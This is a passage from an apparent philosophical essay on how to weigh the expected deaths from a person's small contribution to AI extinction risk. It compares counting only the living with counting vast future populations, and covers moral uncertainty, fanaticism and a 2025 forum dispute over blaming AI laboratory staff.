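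Some of the new people will cause fatal accidents. The typical American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in 100 is involved in a fatal one. As the effects spread over many generations, the trip could cause thousands of deaths. It could also prevent just as many, but if harms count more than benefits, the two don't cancel out. If a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented, a trip that causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others is as bad as one that causes 500 and prevents none, and buying a pint of milk wouldn't justify it.

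MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to a pair of magic dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar, but you also either save or kill a stranger, with roughly equal chances. Most people who believe in a strong duty not to harm would refuse to roll. By the same reasoning, they should avoid driving, working and having children, and do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to show that something is wrong with the usual views about harm.

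The conclusion is even stranger if preventing someone's existence counts as a harm and harms count more than benefits. The trip to the supermarket replaces many future people with others, so the shopper would be responsible for enormous net harm. The total view avoids this because replacing a million people with a million equally happy ones leaves total wellbeing unchanged. So someone who wants to include lost future lives should count them as a change in total wellbeing, not as individual victims.

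#### Ways to avoid paralysis

The philosopher James Lenman suggests ignoring effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. Suppose we ignored any effect below some fixed probability, and pressing a button had slightly less than that probability of killing one person. If we then learned that it could kill a million people with the same probability, we would surely have to reconsider ignoring the risk. For the same reason, a contributor can't dismiss a one-in-a-million risk without considering how many people it could kill.

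One could also say that people aren't responsible for what others freely choose to do later. MacAskill and Mogensen offer a counterexample, an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. Selling seems wrong even though a competitor will make the sale if the trader refuses. A forum post, *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, replies that we blame the arms trader but not everyone in the supply chains that made the murders possible. It proposes a narrower idea of cause, under which a schoolteacher doesn't cause the birth of a former student's child, even if the child would never have been born without the teacher.

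This is a promising way to excuse the shopper, but it is less clear how it applies to AI workers. Someone who designs a dangerous system looks more like the arms trader, while someone who makes chips for many purposes looks more like the supply chain. The arms trader example also shows that Δp can understate responsibility. If another engineer would otherwise do exactly the same work, the contributor's Δp is zero, but many people would still think the contributor shared responsibility for the result.

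A third defence is that the trip is fair to everyone beforehand, since each person is as likely to gain as to lose. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients. They think it would be wrong to use the ambulance even if it made everyone in town safer. If they are right, Bostrom's calculation that launching superintelligence could raise everyone's life expectancy doesn't settle whether a company may launch it. Some people would probably accept the ambulance, though, especially if everyone in town had voted for it.

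MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future. The expected benefit of such a life is also in the distant future, so the person is no longer weighing a small present benefit against huge future harms. They admit that this makes morality extremely demanding. This solution also leads non-consequentialists to much the same way of life as consequentialists.

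An easier solution is to stop giving harms extra weight when the effects are so remote that nobody can tell whether harms or benefits are more likely, though this means giving up part of the usual view of harm. The deaths that the shopper causes and prevents then cancel out, but the contributor's 8,000 expected deaths remain because the example assumes that their work makes extinction more likely.

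### The consistency argument

A contributor might say they do their work for the long-term future because AI could help humanity settle other star systems. The consistency argument is that anyone who uses a vast future to justify the work must also count the loss of that future if the work causes extinction.

Suppose the work adds 10^-7 to the probability of a future with 10^30 lives, for instance by making space travel possible, but also adds 10^-6 to the probability of losing that future to extinction.

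| What the estimate counts | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives as a gain, present deaths as a loss | 10^23 lives | 8,000 deaths |
| Future lives on both sides | 10^23 lives | 10^24 lives |

In the first row, almost any risk would look acceptable. In the second, the loss is ten times the gain whether the future holds 10^16 lives or 10^52, because the size of the future cancels out. The contributor then has to show that the work makes a good future more likely overall.

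The argument doesn't prove that lost future lives count. A contributor can avoid it by leaving the vast future out of both the harms and the benefits, and justifying the work by its benefits to living people. The work then has to bring success forward by about 68 minutes for each microdoom it adds.

A more subtle reply starts from Mogensen's point that a better outcome can justify an act without making it a duty. The contributor could say that future lives help to justify the work, but that nobody could complain if those lives were lost. This view is coherent, but it can't justify work that makes those lives less likely. Similarly, a surgeon can't justify a dangerous operation by the years of life it might add if it shortens patients' lives on average.

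To be consistent, critics who blame a contributor for 10 billion lost future lives should credit an employee who lowers the risk by one microdoom with protecting the same number. They should also accept that people who could have lowered the risk and didn't, including the baker and perhaps the critics themselves, failed to protect billions of lives.

### The 2025 dispute over laboratory staff

In 2025, people on an internet forum argued over whether those who work at AI laboratories are evil. One participant wanted to stigmatise and ostracise them until they quit. An Anthropic employee who works on making the company's systems more capable replied that working at an AI laboratory takes less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, even though the laboratory could do much more damage. The first participant answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence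 could kill about 8 billion.

That comparison includes only the deaths of people alive today. At a 10% risk, the AI industry's expected toll is 800 million deaths, equal to a century of deaths from tobacco. If one accepts that estimate, the accusation is extremely serious even without counting future lives.

Another participant insisted that causing extinction is much worse than killing 8 billion people because the future is so much larger. Someone asked why this mattered, since 8 billion deaths might already outweigh the lives that AI medicine could save. The reply was about how long to delay AI, not about whom to blame. If future people don't count, building AI soon may be the best chance that living people have of avoiding death from old age. One might then delay only if each year of waiting lowered the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The participant warned that a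 society that kept accepting a 1% yearly risk in exchange for faster progress would probably die out within a century. (The probability is about 63%.)

Another reader objected that people would not have to keep taking such gambles once they had superintelligence. This reader also thought a delay of about ten years would probably make sense even if only living people counted. If so, the larger figure matters mainly for deciding whether to wait much longer than that.

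Nor did everyone who used the smaller figure mean exactly the people now alive. One participant distinguished three ways of counting the loss if humanity died out in 2035:

- only those already born in 2025 who were still living ten years later
- the whole population at the time, including children born since 2025
- that population and all the later generations it would have produced

The participant guessed that the first view was the least common. Most people would surely count a child born in 2030 and killed in 2035 as a victim, whatever they thought about children who were never born.

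Much of the dispute was about what the employees knew and intended, which does not depend on S. The Anthropic employee believed that the work lowered existential risk on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a terrible mistake. At those odds, the expected effect is positive if a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good, and negative if it would do more than three times as much. In both cases, the sign is the same whether S is 8 billion or 10^30.

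The employee also said that people who don't believe their work is dangerous differ from people who knowingly cause harm. Others replied that ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who has heard the warnings, and that the law sometimes holds companies liable for harm they took care to avoid. The employee accepted that people in this position could fairly be accused of negligence or wilful ignorance. Several participants distinguished between doing something evil and being an evil person.

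When the discussion turned to Nazi crimes, an alignment researcher at OpenAI called the comparison abhorrent and pointed out that those killings happened, while deaths from AI are hypothetical. Expected harm doesn't reflect that difference, but people usually blame a drunk driver who kills a child much more than one who gets home safely, even if both took the same risk.

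## Choosing a figure when the moral question is unsettled

Someone who is unsure which view of future people is right may still have to decide whether to take a job. How much the moral question matters to that decision depends on the size of their share of the risk and on what else the job would achieve.

### When the choice of S changes the answer

The expected loss reaches one life when the risk share is 1/S. The table's last column gives the expected loss at a risk share of 10^-12.

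| What S counts | S | Risk share that costs one life | Loss at 10^-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 × 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^-10 | 0.008 lives |
| Lives on Earth, at a 20% risk per century | 5 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.05 lives |
| Lives on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | 10^-16 | 10,000 lives |
| Lives in space or in digital minds | 10^30 | 10^-30 | 10^18 lives |

A contributor with a Δp of 10^-6 is far above the threshold in every row, so nobody who uses one of these figures can call the expected harm negligible. Below about 10^-10, whether the harm is negligible depends on S. If a ten-year career of 17,000 working hours adds one microdoom, each minute of work adds about 10^-12. That is an expected loss of 0.008 lives if only the living count and 10,000 lives if S is 10^16.

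One expected death is only a convenient threshold. About one American motorist in 100 eventually has a fatal accident, so people accept about 0.01 expected deaths for a lifetime of driving. By that standard, the threshold for extinction risk, counting only people alive today, is closer to 10^-12.

The table leaves out views on which S is negative, such as the strict asymmetry, and views on which S is undefined, such as the view that different populations are incomparable. Someone who holds one of those views could deny that the contributor's work makes the outcome worse.

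S also matters at much higher risk shares if the work has a benefit to weigh against the risk. Suppose the contributor adds one microdoom but brings a successful superintelligence forward by a day, which prevents 170,000 deaths. If only the living count, the work prevents 162,000 more deaths than it causes. The expected harm exceeds the benefit once S is above 1.7 × 10^11, about 21 times the number of people now alive. The work still looks worthwhile with a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, which puts S below that threshold, but not with a constant risk of 1%, which puts S at 10^12.

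### Whether the living are enough

Häggström calls future lives a detour because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. In a well-known 2022 forum post, a 23-year-old man in Britain made the same case with a calculation. He combined two published forecasts and got a 3.7% chance that AI would kill him within 30 years, compared with 5.3% for all other causes. If he died in that period, there was therefore a 41% chance (3.7/9) that AI would be the cause.

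One of the two forecasts was a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if someone builds AI as capable as a person. That includes futures in which AI disempowers people without killing them, so 3.7% is too high a reading of the forecasts. (The author thought the forecasts were too low, and guessed 25%.) But even 1% would be a serious danger to a young man, whether or not he counted people not yet born.

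It is harder to show that preventing extinction should come before other good causes. Another forum post estimated the cost of saving one living person: $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through preventing pandemics, $1,250 through preventing nuclear war and $4,500 through global health charities. AI safety looks 12 times as cost-effective as global health, but the $375 figure depends on a guess that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk, or $3 million per microdoom. The guesses that Greaves and MacAskill used imply $100 million per microdoom, or $12,500 per living person saved. Global health then looks almost three times as cost-effective as AI safety, and no one has the evidence to say which guess is closer.

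A fairly small weight on future people would settle the comparison. Even at $100 million per microdoom, AI safety would match global health if S were about 22 billion. According to the 2022 post, valuing the future at two to ten times the present would probably be enough, and nobody needs 10^30.

Someone who counts only the living also has little reason to treat extinction as a special kind of disaster. The cost comparison assumed that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people on average. A one-in-a-million chance of that war means 5,000 expected deaths, while the same chance of extinction means 8,000. But if S is 10^16 and the survivors of the war would rebuild, extinction is two million times worse than the war.

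So a microdoom is a serious harm even if we count only people alive today. But counting only them doesn't justify giving extinction priority over everything else, or ruling out a risky project that would save many of them.

### Weighting each view by its credence

People who are unsure about a fact usually weight each possibility by its probability. Someone unsure which moral view is right could do the same, multiplying the loss under each view by their credence in it (how confident they are that it is right) and adding up the results.

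Suppose someone gives a 1% credence to the total view and 99% to a view on which only the living count. If S is 10^16 on the total view, one microdoom costs:

0.01 × 10^10 + 0.99 × 8,000 = 100,007,920 lives

Almost all of this comes from the view the person thinks is almost certainly wrong. The result is different if the future is likely to be short.

| S on the total view | Contribution of the total view at 1% credence | Contribution of the living-only view at 99% credence | Credence at which the two are equal |
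|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^10 | 500 lives | 7,920 lives | 14% |
| 10^12 | 10,000 lives | 7,920 lives | 0.8% |
| 10^16 | 10^8 lives | 7,920 lives | About one in a million |
| 10^30 | 10^22 lives | 7,920 lives | About one in 10^20 |

In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) compared the total view with the average view, two variable value theories and two person-affecting views. As the possible future population grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while the stakes on any rival that favours taking the risk stay below some fixed amount. They proved that, with a large enough population, the credence-weighted sum ranks options the same way as the total view, however low one's credence in that view is.

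They also checked whether real populations are large enough. In their example, 7 billion people live in each century and humanity lasts another million years on average, which gives an expected 7 × 10^13 future lives. The present generation can lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. That saves 700 million future lives on average, and the wellbeing given up is equal to 7 million lives. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the net loss on a person-affecting view, so the sacrifice has the higher expected value for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

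The ratio is far more extreme for settling space. If people settled one in a million of the galaxy's planets, and each settlement was small, lasted 200,000 years and had half Earth's quality of life, a credence of about one in 100 million would be enough.

#### When the weighted sum favours extinction

The weighted sum doesn't always make extinction a larger loss. The stakes on a critical-level view also grow without limit, and they can be negative. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several such views has the same effect as putting all of it in one view, whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of the others. For example, a 1% credence in the total view, whose critical level is zero, and a 9% credence in a critical level of 12 are equivalent to a 10% credence in a critical level of 10.8. With those credences, if 10^16 future people each had a welfare of 10, one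 microdoom would count as a gain equal to 80 million lives.

Greaves and Ord think this is unlikely to matter much, because future lives will probably be better than the average of the plausible critical levels. They also think the total view would probably outweigh any other serious theory. But they don't consider the strict asymmetry, on which misery counts against survival and happiness can't make up for it. If one future life in ten were miserable, a 10% credence in that view would outweigh a 1% credence in the total view. An estimate decided by the largest values, including negative ones, would then again count extinction as a gain.

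### Comparing value across theories

The weighted sum adds lives on one view to lives on another, as if both used the same unit. Greaves and Ord show why this is a problem with a choice between two populations:

- four people with a wellbeing of 50 each, for a total of 200
- 16 people with a wellbeing of 25 each, for a total of 400

The larger population is 200 points better on the total view and 25 points worse on the average view. If we give each view 50% credence, the larger population's expected value is 87.5 points higher. But the average view does not fix the size of its unit. If we multiplied all its values by a million, its rankings would stay the same, but the smaller population's expected value across the two views would be about 12.5 million points higher.

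One solution is to find something the theories agree on. The total view and the living-only view both hold that extending an existing person's life is good, so the calculations above give it the same value on both views. This is a natural choice for these two views, but common ground is harder to find between views that disagree about what value is.

Another is to treat the theories equally, for instance by setting the difference between the best and worst options to the same size on every theory. Take the contributor who adds one microdoom and brings success forward by a day, and suppose the only options are to do the work or not. Doing the work is better on the living-only view and worse on the total view. If both differences have the same size, 99% of the weight is for doing the work and 1% is against. If a living person's life instead has the same value on both views, the same moral beliefs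 give a gain of about 160,000 lives on one side and a loss of 100 million on the other.

Applying the equal-say method to one decision at a time has the odd result that adding an option can change how much each theory counts. Measuring the differences across all possible options avoids this, but nobody has a precise way of listing those options. Greaves and Ord find that the total view can still outweigh the others on some versions of this method, in more complicated circumstances. So the size of the future alone doesn't guarantee that the larger figure is the one to use.

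A person could avoid comparing theories by acting on the one they find most likely. For someone 99% confident that only the living count, S would be 8 billion. This works less well when credences are spread more evenly, because a person might have only 10% credence in the most likely theory and be 90% sure that the option it favours is much worse than another. The result also depends on how one counts theories, since splitting the total view into several versions could stop any of them from being the most likely.

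### A moral parliament

Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to one's credence in it, and imaginary delegates bargain and vote on what to do. If one's credence in the total view were 1%, it would get one seat in 100.

If there were only one question to vote on, a single delegate would almost never affect the result. Over many questions, the delegates could trade votes. The delegate for the total view would care about extinction far more than anything else, and could support the others on health care and taxes in return for their votes on AI safety. The parliament would probably agree to precautions that burden living people only slightly. It would be much less likely to agree to a 50-year delay that prevented most living people from benefiting from longer lives.

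This seems closer to how a reasonable person would treat a view they mostly reject. But the outcome depends on the voting rules, which questions the delegates can trade over, and how one divides similar theories into parties. With simple majority voting and no trading, delegates with 51% of the seats could ignore the other 49%. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also borrow voting methods for theories that don't share a common scale of value. Such methods can help someone choose what to do, but they don't produce a value of S to multiply by Δp.

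### Tiny chances of enormous value

Uncertainty about the facts causes a similar problem even for someone who is sure that the total view is right. If crossing a street, Häggström's example, had only a 10^-30 chance of causing extinction, the expected loss would be 8 × 10^-21 lives if only the living count, one life if S is 10^30, and 10^22 lives if S is 10^52. Häggström would not object to a taxi driver's manoeuvre, or to the release of a new AI system, if the chance of disaster were that small.

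As with the trip to the supermarket, crossing the street might be as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, and the two chances would then cancel out. But with S at 10^52, they would have to match to within one part in 10^22 for the expected effect to be smaller than one life. Even the slightest evidence that one chance was larger would outweigh every ordinary reason for crossing the street.

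Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous value outweigh any ordinary, certain good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of rejecting it has serious drawbacks. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. The person dies that night, after 50,000 trades have left them with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21.

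There are three ways to respond:

- **Accept every trade.** Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Refuse one of the trades.** They call this timidity, because at some point the person turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- **Deny transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

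A reckless person who considers a future with 10^52 lives must also consider infinite futures. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite future is better than any sure benefit, the same chance of an infinite future must be at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build an excellent finite utopia and are nearly certain that nobody can ever create infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything on research into infinite value instead, and would continue until they were completely certain of failure.

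Recklessness also conflicts with simple rules about gambles. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the average, so the average is infinite, although every possible result saves a finite number. Someone who goes by the average should therefore prefer the gamble to any of its possible results, and would want to exchange whatever result they got for another try. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory, including theories that don't use averages.

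A blog post written in reply, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), describes decision theory as a tool that people can stop using when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. That is sensible when the stakes are 10^50,000 years of life, but less helpful to a contributor, who needs to know whether the tool has already broken at 10^-6 and 8 billion people, or only breaks at 10^16 or 10^30.

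### Putting a limit on value

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on the value of good outcomes, much as variable value theories limit the value of adding people. If the limit is 10^12 good lives, the expected loss from one microdoom is at most a million lives, and the expected loss from a 10^-30 chance of extinction is at most 10^-18 lives.

The limit makes the value of what happens here depend on events far away. If a distant galaxy already contained an enormous number of happy beings, the universe would be close to its limit, and saving humanity would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could not be trivial just because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago. A defender could apply the limit only to human history, but would then have to explain why other beings don't count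 towards it.

Near the limit, a person also has to be extremely cautious. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life would take someone almost all the way to the maximum. They can choose between two coin tosses:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The additional years in B add almost nothing, so the extra second of misery can make A the better choice. Few people would agree.

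A limit on value doesn't help someone who also weights moral theories by credence. Suppose they and every theory they take seriously rank gambles by expected utility, and they never go against what all of those theories agree on. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their own scale of value is a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If one of those scales has no upper limit, the sum has none either. So someone who is 99.9% sure that value has a limit would still be reckless, unless they changed how they handle moral uncertainty.

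### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, whom Häggström cites on the dispute over tiny probabilities, has studied this approach.

In its simplest form, a rule that ignores outcomes below a threshold probability fails because people can describe outcomes as finely as they like. A 10% chance of extinction can be divided into a very large number of much smaller chances, each of extinction by a particular method at a particular second. If each is below the threshold, the rule ignores the whole 10%.

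Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme ones at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Suppose that total is one in 100,000. A 10% risk of extinction is far too likely to ignore, and an increase from 10% to 10.0001% counts in full. The contributor's 8,000 expected deaths therefore still count, even though their own Δp is below the threshold. The method does ignore the best one in 100,000 of possible futures.

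Ignoring the best, least likely futures can reduce the cosmic figure, but not always by much. The person in the earlier example gives a 9.9% chance to settling the Solar System, 0.1% to settling the Milky Way and one in a billion to filling the Milky Way with digital minds, for an average of 10^36 lives. Ignoring the best one in 100,000 of futures removes the digital minds and lowers the average to about 10^33. Ignoring the best 0.2% also removes the Milky Way and lowers it to about 10^26. To reach the 10^14 lives expected on Earth, the person would have to ignore a probability of about 10%, which people don't do in ordinary life.

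Any threshold gives strange results near it. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And with a threshold of 0.00001, a person could still have to give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of something large enough, which is hardly less fanatical than doing so for a chance of 0.00001.

### A small share of a large risk

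A contributor might compare one microdoom to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with any amount of good you name. You almost certainly don't believe him, but he can always promise enough to make the expected value of handing it over positive. If it is reasonable to keep the wallet anyway, it might seem just as reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people.

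The stranger's promise is almost certainly false, whereas extinction has a 10% chance in the contributor's example and only the difference one person makes is tiny. Elections are similar, since one of the candidates will win even though one vote hardly ever changes the result.

A million people could safely ignore the stranger, but if every contributor ignored their own share of the extinction risk, together they would ignore the whole 10%. Contractualists face the same problem if they judge contributors separately. A single contributor could also ignore the risk from their whole career by considering it one minute at a time.

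Häggström gives a similar warning about AI releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a number he calls his Faust parameter. If companies accepted a 2% chance of extinction with each new system, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

A consequentialist who looks only at their own effect could reply that the calculation is the same in both cases, because the contributor can't control the other 99,999 people and their own decision still has only a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. That is correct, but the chance isn't zero. The evidence also differs. Nobody can estimate whether a mugger has magical powers, whereas a contributor can at least study how their work affects a system that experts consider dangerous.

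Greaves and Ord think that reducing extinction risk is more like buying insurance than like Pascal's mugging. People sensibly insure their homes although the chance of a claim is well under 1%, and Greaves and Ord don't think anyone should have a credence much below 1% in the total view. The comparison is fair for a decision that changes the risk a lot, but it is weaker for a change of one microdoom, because a 1% credence multiplied by one microdoom is one in 100 million.

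A very large future can also be very unlikely even when extinction isn't. If someone expects a 10% chance of extinction but only a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^45 digital lives, the 8,000 expected deaths come from the 10% chance of extinction, while nearly all of the estimate that includes future lives comes from the one-in-a-billion chance.

### Whether future people swamp the living

In January 2026 Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, objected that giving full weight to 10^23 or more future people makes everyone alive today count for almost nothing. He said he would reject any moral view with that result even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

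His own judgements about delay fit the present-deaths figure. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. At 62 million deaths a year, the one-year delay would lose 62 million lives and save 800 million, while the ten-year delay would lose 620 million and save only 80 million. With S at 10^16, however, the ten-year delay would be worthwhile, because it would save 10^14 lives, more than 100,000 times as many as it would lose.

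Someone who holds the total view can reply that each living person still counts as much as before. Adding future people makes the living a smaller part of the total, just as any one person is already a tiny part of 8 billion. A government can spend money to protect a whole country without treating a single patient as worthless.

This answers the objection that living people lose their value, but not the worry about what people could do to them. With 10^23 future lives at stake, killing half of the world's population would improve the expected outcome if it raised the chance of that future by more than 4 × 10^-14. Barnett is right that this is hard to accept. One can avoid this conclusion and still count future lives by holding that people have rights that a better outcome doesn't override. One could also limit the value of the future or use a moral parliament to settle the conflict.

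Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years. This is a strong objection to most claims about the distant future, but it is weaker for extinction, because extinction is permanent. Barnett answers that AI successors would take over, so delaying AI might have little lasting effect and only postpone a transition that will happen anyway. Even then, as he says, killing everyone alive would be a disaster.

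A contributor faces a conflict between present and future people only if the work benefits people alive today. Without that benefit, a microdoom is bad for both groups. So only people who claim that faster progress will save lives need to decide how much the future counts.

### How to report an estimate

A single number is easy to remember and compare, but it hides the choice of S. A reader told that a career has an expected harm of 100 million lives can't tell that the figure came from a 1% credence in the total view and an assumed future of 10^16 people. If another author used a 20% risk per century, the same credence would give about 8,400 lives. The two authors would disagree about the other dangers humanity will face, but readers would probably think they disagreed about AI.

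An alternative is to give one row for each moral view. Mogensen evaluates extinction separately under several theories, including the total, average and critical-level views. The table does the same for one microdoom, with and without the benefit of bringing success forward by a day. It assumes that extinction leaves no successors whose welfare counts.

| View | One microdoom | With success one day sooner |
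|---|---|---|
| Only the living count | 8,000 deaths | 162,000 fewer deaths |
| All lives on Earth count, at a 20% risk per century | 50,000 lives lost | 120,000 lives gained |
| All lives on Earth count, at a 1% risk per century | 1 million lives lost | 830,000 lives lost |
| All lives on Earth count, for a billion years | 10 billion lives lost | About 10 billion lives lost |
| Lives in space and in digital minds also count | 10^24 lives lost | About 10^24 lives lost |
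| Only misery counts among future people | Probably a gain | Probably a gain |
| Different populations are incomparable | No figure | No figure |

A table lets readers find the view they hold or apply their own credences, and see that the day gained changes the answer in only some rows. But because a table gives every row the same space, readers could mistake the seven rows for equally plausible answers, or take the middle one as a compromise. The author should therefore say which rows they find credible and why.

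An estimator can also report only the risk share, as people who use microdooms do. But a risk of one in a million sounds safe to many people, as one in 50 million did to the physicists who wrote about the collider. The risk share also needs a definition that specifies whether it refers to extinction or to any existential catastrophe, what period it covers and what would have happened without the person.

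These formats work best together. An estimate could start with the risk share and its range, say 10^-7 to 10^-5, and convert that to 800 to 80,000 expected deaths among the living. It could then add rows for future people, each with its assumptions. Every entry should be rounded, for example to 8,000 rather than 7,920, because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.
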